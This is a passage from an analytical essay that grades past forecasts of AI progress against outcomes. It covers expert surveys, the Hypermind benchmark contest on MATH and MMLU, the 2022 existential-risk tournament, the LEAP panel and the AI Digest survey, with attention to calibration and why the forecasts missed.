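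The answers on full automation of labour show how much wording matters when the event is remote. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. In all three waves, respondents put it more than sixty years later. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they note two differences between the questions. The HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the automation question didn't, and the automation question alone followed a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. In 2023 they also asked researchers how far their own subfield had come towards human-level performance and how long that had taken, then extended the same rate forward. The median subfield would reach that level in 19 years, compared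 with 24 years for HLMI and 93 years for full automation.

These choices will also affect how the forecasts of HLMI, meaning machines that can do everything better and more cheaply than people, are graded. In the 2016 survey, the 10% year for HLMI is 2025 on the averaged curve, 2031 by the median of those who named years and 2036 by the median of those who gave probabilities. If HLMI arrives in 2028, it will fall within the range from the averaged curve but earlier than the range from either median. The averaged curve's 10% year for full automation of labour is 2036.

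## The 2021 to 2025 contest on benchmark scores

Grading forecasts of benchmark scores takes less judgment than grading the researcher surveys, where graders have to decide whether a laboratory could have built, say, a laundry robot if it had tried. In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks. Forecasters submitted whole probability distributions, so graders can compare their ranges directly with the results.

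For each benchmark, participants forecast the highest score any AI system would have reached by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, with larger shares for the later years. Steinhardt estimated that 60 to 70 people took part and that the average payment was about $20 per question.

MATH consists of about 12,000 contest problems for school students. A system has to work out each answer instead of choosing from a list. A gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad solved about 90% of the problems. MMLU's multiple-choice exams cover 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can name what people are doing with everyday objects in short videos. The fourth benchmark tests robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. It measures a system's accuracy after an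 attacker has made changes to the pictures that are too small for people to notice but are chosen to make the system fail.

### The 2022 results

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result on 30 June 2022 | Position in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside, above the median |
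| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside, below the median |

The MMLU result, like the one on MATH, was in the far upper tail of the forecasts. The other two results were somewhat towards the edges, but the forecasters had considered such scores plausible. If four 90% ranges are well calibrated and the questions are independent, two or more will miss about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so missing both is weaker evidence of poor calibration than it would be if the questions were independent. The size of the MATH error is harder to explain away. The record was 6.9% when the contest opened, so the median forecast implied a rise of about six points, but the actual rise was 43 points.

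In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) started with Google's PaLM, a general language model that solved 8.8% of the MATH problems. They trained it further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, and the resulting model, Minerva, solved 33.6%. They then had Minerva attempt each problem 64 times and took its most common answer, which raised the score to 50.3%. Voting helps because mistakes lead to many different wrong answers, while correct attempts all give the same one.

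In 2021, two people publicly doubted the MATH forecasts because they seemed too high. Steinhardt was surprised that the median for 2025 was as high as 52%, since he had expected the problems to stay hard for AI. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part in the contest, expected less progress than the crowd on both MATH and MMLU. He reports in *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022) that he missed badly on two questions but still finished 70th of 146 because the crowd had missed badly too.

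Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the MATH record in 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record and a particular interest in AI. Minerva's 50.3% was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, even though Google reached it in 2022, four years early. A Samotsvety forecast for 2022 would presumably have put that score much further out in the tail.

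From the four results, Steinhardt drew the worrying lesson that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than forecasters expected and its robustness more slowly. But the evidence on robustness is thin, because it comes from one question, on which the outcome was inside the range and less than four points below the median.

### The 2023 results

In the summer of 2022, Hypermind's forecasters, who now knew about Minerva, gave distributions for scores in June 2023. Their July medians were 64.1% for MATH and 72.5% for MMLU, and the actual results were 69.6% and 86.4%. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt found that the MATH result fell inside Hypermind's distribution, which was narrower than his own, but that the MMLU result again fell far outside Hypermind's distribution.

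Forecasters could have done a simple calculation suggesting that their MMLU forecasts were too low. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%. On science and mathematics, which make up 19 of the 57 subjects, it scored 54.9%, compared with Minerva's 75.0%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the rest would gain 20.1 × 19/57 = 6.7 points over Chinchilla and reach 74.2% without any new technique. Hypermind's median forecast for a year later was below 74.2%. Steinhardt published this calculation in July, about a month before Hypermind stopped taking forecasts.

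The actual scores on both benchmarks fell within the Metaculus community's ranges and within Steinhardt's own. His 80% range for MATH was 55% to 90%, and his 50% range for MMLU was 77% to 89%. Steinhardt looked at Metaculus's MATH forecast before he settled on his own and raised his median from 71% to 73% to move closer to it, so his successes are not independent of Metaculus's.

The MATH range was also very wide given what anyone could have known in advance. A record can't fall, so the outcome had to lie between 50.3% and 100%. A forecaster who knew only this, and thought every score in between equally likely, would have given an 80% range of 55% to 95%, only five points wider than Steinhardt's. Steinhardt added more information on MMLU, where the same forecaster would have given a 50% range of 76% to 92%, four points wider than his. His forecasts were clearly better than Hypermind's, mainly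 because his ranges were wide enough to allow for surprises.

Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he had been right for the right reasons. He guessed that the largest part of the gain on MATH, about eight points, came from training GPT-4 on correct step-by-step solutions it had written itself, and that most of the rest came from a larger and better-trained model. He had listed most of these sources of progress in advance, but had forgotten that companies would train new models on more data.

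In 2023 Steinhardt graded only MATH and MMLU. Over both rounds, three of the six Hypermind outcomes he graded fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, three or more misses in six would happen less than 2% of the time. But the two benchmarks he left out in 2023 were the ones the forecasters had done well on in 2022, so their full record may be somewhat better.

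### The 2024 and 2025 results

No one appears to have published a grade for the last two rounds. Metaculus ran copies of Hypermind's questions and intended them to resolve the same way as the originals (*MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*). Both *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) closed in June 2025 and were still unresolved that autumn.

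The missing rulings hardly matter for MATH, because the best score to date cannot fall over time. Metaculus resolved a separate question, Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), at 94.8% on 1 January 2025. The best score was therefore at least 94.8% in June 2025 and, if counted the same way, at most 94.8% in June 2024.

| 30 June | Median MATH forecast made in 2021 | Result |
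|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| 2024 | 31% | 69.6% to 94.8% |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The 2021 forecast for 2025 had a range of roughly 40% to 60%. AI passed the top of that range two years early, and the final result was at least 35 percentage points above it. Steinhardt did not state the range's confidence level, but if it was an 80% range, its interval score is about 20 + 10 × 35 = 370, where lower is better. A range of 7% to 100%, which excludes only a fall in the record, would have scored 93. Participants could revise their forecasts in later rounds, so this score applies to what they believed before Minerva.

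Disputes about the rules could change the exact results. *HARP* (2024), which introduced a harder set of contest problems, notes that the MATH scores for OpenAI's o1 models come from a subset of 500 problems. The 94.8% is one of those scores. On the full benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 86.5%, still far above the forecasters' range. The 2023 record also came from those 500 problems, and Steinhardt accepted it.

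The other dispute is whether a model may run code. GPT-4 solved 84.3% of MATH by running code in August 2023. One of the benchmark's creators objected that code turns many of the problems into a search through possible answers, while another reader found nothing in the Metaculus rules against using it. Even without that score, the 2024 result was more than twice the median forecast made in 2021.

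The forecasts made after Minerva did much better. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% for 2024 and 88% for 2025, and those for MMLU were 88% and 93% for the same years. The 2025 median for MATH was about seven points too low. The MMLU medians were close, since Google's Gemini Ultra reached 90.0% in December 2023 and OpenAI's o1 reached 92.3% in September 2024. Steinhardt's median for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, and his 90% range extended to 97.5%. That is higher than even the 2025 result, so the 2024 result can't have exceeded his range. However, Forecasting Research's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament on existential risks underestimated both benchmarks for 2024.

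### Explanations for the misses

Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution participants could enter. Lifland complained about this when he published his forecasts, before anyone knew the results. Afterwards he estimated a 40% chance that a more flexible interface would have brought the 2022 MMLU result inside his 90% range, and perhaps inside the crowd's. On MATH, he had not used all the width the interface allowed, and he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with a more flexible interface.

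Other evidence suggests that the interface was only part of the problem. Samotsvety used a tool without such limits and still expected much slower progress on MATH, though Lifland was a member of the group, so its forecast is not entirely separate evidence. On Metaculus, where forecasters can combine several curves to make long tails, Lifland found that outcomes landed in the most surprising 5% of his distributions too often. A limit on width also can't easily explain why the 2022 medians were 38 points too low on MATH and 10 points too low on MMLU.

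One participant recalled that Hypermind also displayed the current record next to the question, which may have led poorly informed forecasters to choose lower numbers. Commenting on the 2023 results, the same participant recalled the width limit as part of "last year's version", so the limit may have affected the second MMLU miss too.

Low pay is another possible explanation, since $20 buys little research. But Samotsvety was paid far more and also expected slow progress, and Metaculus forecasters did better than Hypermind's on the same questions in 2023. The participant who criticised the interface also thought that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI. That would fit with their median forecast being lower than the score two existing models could have achieved together.

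The forecasters were unlucky with the timing of the MATH record. Google published Minerva's score on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. Had it published a day later, the record would still have been 6.9%, and the median forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. But the forecasters would then have missed the following year's record instead, for which the 2021 median was 21%. AI could already do better than the 12.7% forecast without Google's special training, although the published record did not yet show it. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, a general model that OpenAI already offered to the public, it solved 19.1% of the problems.

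That gap between ability and published scores is typical of a new benchmark. When participants made their 2021 forecasts, researchers had reported MATH results only for GPT-2 and GPT-3 and had not tried methods such as voting. The AI researcher Owain Evans argued afterwards that forecasters should have predicted a much wider range of outcomes, with more than a 5% chance of a score as high as 80%. He pointed to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland agreed that he had paid too little attention to such cases and gave SuperGLUE as another example, a set of language tests on which AI overtook people in about a year and a half.

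Evans admitted that he was arguing with hindsight, and neither he nor Lifland had counted how often this happens with new benchmarks, so their examples may be unusually fast. Still, the forecasters knew in 2021 that researchers had tried few models on MATH, which was a reason to extend their ranges upwards. A lack of earlier results can't excuse the 2023 miss on MMLU, because researchers had been publishing MMLU scores since 2020.

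## The 2022 existential risk tournament and the panels that followed

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, and the first Hypermind results came in that summer. It was much larger than the Hypermind tournament, asked about two of the same benchmarks, and gave participants months to debate them. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, recruited 169 people: 89 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments) and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament mainly covered disasters that could kill much of humanity by 2100, but it also included questions about the next few years, which graders can now check.

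### How participants gave their ranges

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), each superforecaster group merged with an expert group, and the combined teams debated again and made new forecasts. In the fourth, teams could revise their answers after reading a summary of another team's discussion. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030. For later years, it rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute.

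On numerical questions such as the cost of training AI, participants gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles, so each stated a 50% and a 90% range. Hadshar's 90% range for a whole group runs from the median of the members' 5th percentiles to the median of their 95th percentiles. This method hides disagreement. If one forecaster's range for a date is 2026 to 2034 and another's is 2056 to 2064, the group range is 2041 to 2049, which is no wider than either person's range and contains no year that either thought likely. The averaging that Grace and colleagues used would give a far wider range.

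### The AI questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four results on AI stand out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three are the record scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, the last of which asks multiple-choice questions about texts several thousand words long. The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school students.

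| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Above the 80% range | Above the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH record | 9.3% | 21.4% | Superforecasters only | Neither group |
| MMLU record | 7.2% | 25% | Superforecasters only | Neither group |
| QuALITY record | 20.1% | 43.5% | Neither group | Neither group |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Both groups (early miss) | Superforecasters only (early miss) |

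The last two columns depend on what the probabilities mean. The institute describes them as the chances that each group gave to "the achieved outcomes". For the benchmarks, this most plausibly means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since forecasters would give almost no chance to an exact score such as 94.8%. On that reading, a result is above the 80% range if its probability is below 10%, and above the 90% range if it is below 5%. The same limits apply to the Olympiad figure, which is the chance of a gold medal by 2025.

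The published percentiles for MATH cast some doubt on the experts' good grade. The AI experts' median for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at 94.8%, which would be at the very top of the experts' 90% range and clearly outside their 80% range. That doesn't fit with a probability of 21.4%. The institute may have graded against a lower score. A smooth curve through the experts' two percentiles gives a 21% chance of a score above roughly 87%, which is close to the 86.5% that Gemini 1.5 Pro reached on the full benchmark. Or the institute may have averaged the experts' individual probabilities, in which case a few high ones could have raised the figure even though the typical expert thought the result very unlikely.

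A fair tally leaves out the Olympiad question. Participants forecast the year of the first gold medal, so the question could have an answer by mid-2025 only if the medal came early.

On the remaining three questions, the superforecasters gave the outcomes an average probability of 12% and the experts 30%. For well-calibrated forecasters, this average should be near 50%, because outcomes are equally likely to fall anywhere in their distributions. If the three questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would average as low as the superforecasters did less than 1% of the time, and as low as the experts did about 12% of the time. But the three scores tend to rise together, so the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than "less than 1%" suggests. Both groups still underestimated the outcome on every question.

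The experts did better because they expected higher scores, even though the gap between their median and 95th percentile was smaller than the superforecasters' on both MATH and MMLU. By August 2023, after a further year of progress, Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'.

### A range that started from an old record

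The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were much worse than their final ones. Google had published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, which raised the record by 43 points in one day. The superforecasters typically submitted their first answers that July, and their 95th percentile for the end of 2024 was 55%. They therefore gave about a 95% chance that the record would rise by less than five points in two and a half years.

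A final record of 94.8% lies almost 40 points above that range. On the interval score, that miss adds a penalty of about 800 points to the score of a 90% range. Anyone who knew about Minerva could have answered "50% to 100%" and scored 50. The superforecasters presumably didn't know about it and spread their uncertainty around the old record of 6.9%. Some may also have run out of time to research the question. The experts' first answers don't show the same mistake.

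The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the later stages. One participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning against underestimating AI again. The final ranges were still too low, but the improvement suggests that much of the initial error came from missing a piece of news.

### The Olympiad gold medal

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that people learned little about progress from the medal, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved.

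A different set of problems could have moved the first gold medal by a year in either direction, which also affects how much the date should count against the forecasters. With one more hard problem on the 2025 paper, both models might have missed gold, and the first medal might have come in 2026. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems had finished one point short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. The superforecasters gave gold by 2025 only a 2.3% chance, which made little allowance for this kind of luck.

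### Spending on training

Participants also forecast the computing cost of the largest AI experiment run by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports medians of $35 million for the superforecasters and $60 million for the experts. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $60 million. If so, the cost had passed the superforecasters' median a year before the forecast period ended. Such estimates are much less certain than benchmark scores, because companies rarely publish what they spend.

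The teams' written arguments help explain the low forecasts. One team observed that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another calculated that the earlier trend implied an experiment costing between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion in 2021, when GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Forecasters had good reason to doubt the trend, but the superforecasters' 5th and 95th percentiles for 2024 and 2050 implied that costs would grow by only 6% to 11% a year, compared with the 34% to 91% that Epoch AI later used in its model of AI progress.

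### Climate technology and simple rules

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to spread much faster than they did.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
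| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Medians can't show whether the forecasters' ranges contained the outcomes, but they do show how wide the ranges had to be. For the price of hydrogen, a superforecaster whose best guess matched the median needed an upper end about 1.7 times that guess, which a cautious person might well have allowed. For carbon capture, the lower end had to be about one thirtieth of the superforecasters' median and one sixtieth of the experts'. The world's plants already captured roughly that amount, 0.01 million tonnes, in 2022, so a forecaster only had to consider it possible that the industry would hardly grow.

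The superforecasters came closer than the experts on both climate questions, but on all four AI questions they gave the actual outcome a lower probability than the experts did. This would make sense if superforecasters generally expect less change than specialists do, which would make them more accurate when a technology stalls and less accurate when it takes off. Six questions are too few to establish that, though the overall scores are consistent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of all the participant groups it compared differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

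Individual participants did far better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two rules that need no judgment, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A rule that does well on such questions may still fail badly on a new benchmark like MATH, where the best score had barely risen before Minerva.

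The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the average participant, enough to beat roughly five-sixths of them. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. Taking a median cancels errors that differ from person to person, so it couldn't help much on the AI questions, where most people erred in the same direction. The institute also found no clear relation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

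### Biological risk: a fast test and a slow laboratory

In a later study, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when language models would gain abilities that might help somebody cause an epidemic. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments. The median expert thought this ability would raise the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic fivefold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most participants expected models to match that team after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

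Most of the participants' 80% ranges probably missed this arrival because it came too early. If a forecaster's median is five years away and the event is equally likely in every month until it happens, the 10% date comes after about nine months, and this ability arrived within a few months. A forecaster's range could still have included it if they had put an unusually large chance on the first few months. This is also one of thirteen capability scenarios, and the institute chose to highlight it because it had come true. A second ability, answering long questions about biological threats, had probably arrived by then too.

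Information about current models could have helped the forecasters here, as it could have with Minerva. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median virologist on the test was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. By April 2025 the best model outperformed 94% of the virologists. So AI went from the level of a median expert to the level of a top team in 14 months, and some of that progress happened before the forecasters answered.

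A different panel then made the opposite error when forecasting performance in a real laboratory instead of on a written test. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group of novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

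| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so the experiment can't show whether the models helped or hurt slightly. But the small sample doesn't explain the forecasting error. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been about 0.4%. We again can't tell from the published medians how many individual ranges contained the result.

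The virologists' median forecast was the furthest from the result despite their laboratory experience, though it is imprecise because there were only 17 of them. They also overestimated how well novices would do without AI, so their main mistake may have been underestimating how hard the tasks are for beginners. In two predictions about AI and biology, the forecasters underestimated models' knowledge and overestimated what novices can do with the models.

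After learning the result, forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if Active Site repeated the experiment with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Parry and colleagues give 6% to 7.5% as the middle half of the answers for 2026. This appears to be the spread of people's best guesses, so a repeat that produced 12% would fall outside it without showing that any forecaster's own range was wrong.

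### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute launched its current panel, LEAP, in 2025 to ask the same people about AI every month until 2028. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Because the panel's members stay largely the same, a change in the answers is less likely to come from a change of respondents than it was in the AI Impacts surveys.

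*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. With that split, if the forecasts follow bell curves and the pooled distribution is perfectly calibrated, the individual experts' 80% ranges contain only about 54% of outcomes.

Few of the panel's forecasts can be graded yet, but one event it was asked about has already happened. In August and September 2025, 277 experts answered questions about AI in science for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Their median forecast was a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. In November 2026 a proof made with AI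 settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

A forecast of 60% by 2040 allows for the event to come in 2026, so its grade depends on how much of the 60% fell in the first 14 months. If the chance of a proof was the same each year while the problem remained open, the forecast implies about 7% by November 2026 and 10% by the middle of 2027. On this calculation, the proof came a few months before the 10% point and counts as an early miss. Experts who expected AI to keep improving would have put less of their probability at the start, so their miss was larger.

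*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports another forecast that is close to its deadline. The panel predicted the longest software tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled person, that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours for the best AI when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, so nearly all the growth the panel expected over eight months had appeared in less than three weeks.

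METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons, which it usually states for 50% success, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the time horizon for 80% success has grown at the same rate since May, it will be about 14 hours at the end of December, four times the experts' median. It would have passed eight hours in about October 2026. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. So far only the medians are clearly too low, and whether the forecasts were early misses depends on how wide the individual ranges were.

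A grader could also easily misread the panel's conditional forecasts. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Here that means an affordable system that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute's headline gives 2050 as the median forecast, but the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%, half of the 80%. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100 moves the 50% year to about 2057 and lowers the probability that it happens between 2039 and 2065 from 50% to 40%.

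## Surveys that asked individuals for explicit ranges

For LEAP and most of the tournament questions, graders have only medians or group percentiles, which don't show how many people's own ranges contained the outcome. Two surveys that opened in November 2024 asked individuals for ranges. The website AI Digest ran one about the end of 2025, and the share of ranges that contained the outcome is public. The other asked about 2027 and 2030, and only a few of its questions are close to being resolved.

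### The AI Digest survey for 2025

For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, recruiting them through Twitter, a mailing list and their own networks. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, compared with 2047 for the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023, although the wording in *AI 2025 Forecasts* covered only cognitive tasks. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

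Respondents gave a best guess for each of seven quantities and could add an 80% range. On each question, between 35% and 39% of those who answered gave a valid range.

| Quantity at the end of 2025 | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
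| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6%, at first 66.3% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

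Of the 906 ranges, 702 (about 77%) contained the outcome. Coverage was 81% on the five benchmarks and 65% on revenue and public concern.

If the 906 ranges were independent tests, chance would typically move the overall coverage rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and 77% would suggest mild overconfidence. But the ranges share only seven outcomes, and coverage varied so much among them that the margin of error is about ten points either way, even if the seven are independent. The result is consistent with ranges that hold 70% of the time in the long run, or 85%. The true margin is probably wider, because the benchmark results are correlated and all seven outcomes come from one year. The figure also describes only the minority who chose to give ranges, and they may have thought harder about uncertainty than the rest.

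Good coverage was also easy to achieve on the benchmarks. The simple method that nearly matched Steinhardt's MATH range takes the gap between the existing record and the maximum score and cuts a tenth off each end. It gives roughly 60% to 96% for SWE-bench Verified, 42% to 94% for Cybench, 32% to 92% for OSWorld and 12% to 90% for FrontierMath. For RE-Bench, where the starting code scores 0, an expert's solution scores 1 and Epoch AI estimates the maximum at 1.82, it gives 0.7 to 1.7. All five ranges contained the outcome. The coverage figures can't show whether respondents' own ranges were any narrower than these.

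Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. Its appendix still discusses the lower figure, so the 85.8% coverage probably refers to that. Coverage of the new result is probably lower, because it is further from the median forecast of 60%. Some respondents may also have ended their ranges just below that result, at 72.4%, the average score of the computer science students whom the survey used as a human comparison. Overall coverage would hardly change: it would be 75% if 70% of the OSWorld ranges contain the new result, as on Cybench, and just under 80% if all of them do.

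The FrontierMath median came within a point of the result partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the record from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. Lifland (2026), in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. Their combined median was 40%.

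The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. Some respondents expected companies to avoid reporting high scores because these might suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. The survey also listed the record as 35%, because its organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents overestimated the score, as did the scenario report AI 2027. Its forecast for mid-2025 was about ten points too high, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026).

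Four more questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models are. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for helping make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. The fourth question was about persuasion, a category OpenAI dropped. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to cancel the weapons question as well, because OpenAI had changed its rating system, so the score includes that question only because of a later decision to count it.

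### The revenue miss

The three companies' annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, 1.9 times the median forecast. 47 of the 111 ranges did not contain that figure.

The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it combined OpenAI's revenue in August 2024 with later figures for the other two companies. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2024 OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, or $6.4 billion together. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so a current figure would have helped but would not have been enough.

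The outdated baseline and the underestimated growth rate contributed almost equally to the error. The true baseline was 1.36 times the one in the survey. Revenue then grew 4.75-fold from the true baseline, which is 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth that the median forecast implied from the old one. Together, these two factors (1.36 × 1.4) made actual revenue 1.9 times the median forecast.

Respondents could have spotted the problem from the survey page, which included OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. If OpenAI's revenue tripled at a steady rate during the year and totaled $11.6 billion, its annualized revenue in December would be about $19 billion, more than the median forecast for all three companies combined.

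Some respondents may have confused annualized revenue with the year's total, which would have led to lower answers. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations and found that nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, two clearly referred to the total and 22 were unclear. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had misread the question this way. But she thinks she got her answer of $17 billion by multiplying the survey's baseline, in which case the misreading made no difference.

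Forecasters outside AI Digest's audience also missed. Eight forecasters who answered the same question on Metaculus had a median of $16.3 billion. The estimate in Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) later rose to $29.8 billion.

### Carlini's 90% ranges for 2027 and 2030

In the other survey, *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked his readers about 30 questions. He asked for the probability of an event in half of them, and for a range that the reader was 90% sure would contain the answer in the other half.

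Before anyone knew the outcomes, Carlini (2025) concluded that the ranges were too narrow. One question asked what percentage of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest. When he plotted the answers, no percentage lay inside more than half of the ranges, although anyone unsure could have answered "0 to 100". Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the actual result, therefore can't exceed half on this question.

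We can therefore tell, without waiting for the contest, that the respondents were overconfident on average. If no possible result falls within more than half of their ranges, a randomly chosen range has at most a 50% chance of containing the actual result, however likely each result is, but the respondents had claimed a 90% chance.

The argument doesn't show which respondents were overconfident. If half of them say 40% to 60%, the other half say 70% to 90%, and the result is 80%, the first half made all the errors, and the second half may have had good reasons to be sure. Passing the test also doesn't show that a group is well calibrated. If everyone says 40% to 60%, the group passes, but a result of 80% would fall outside every range.

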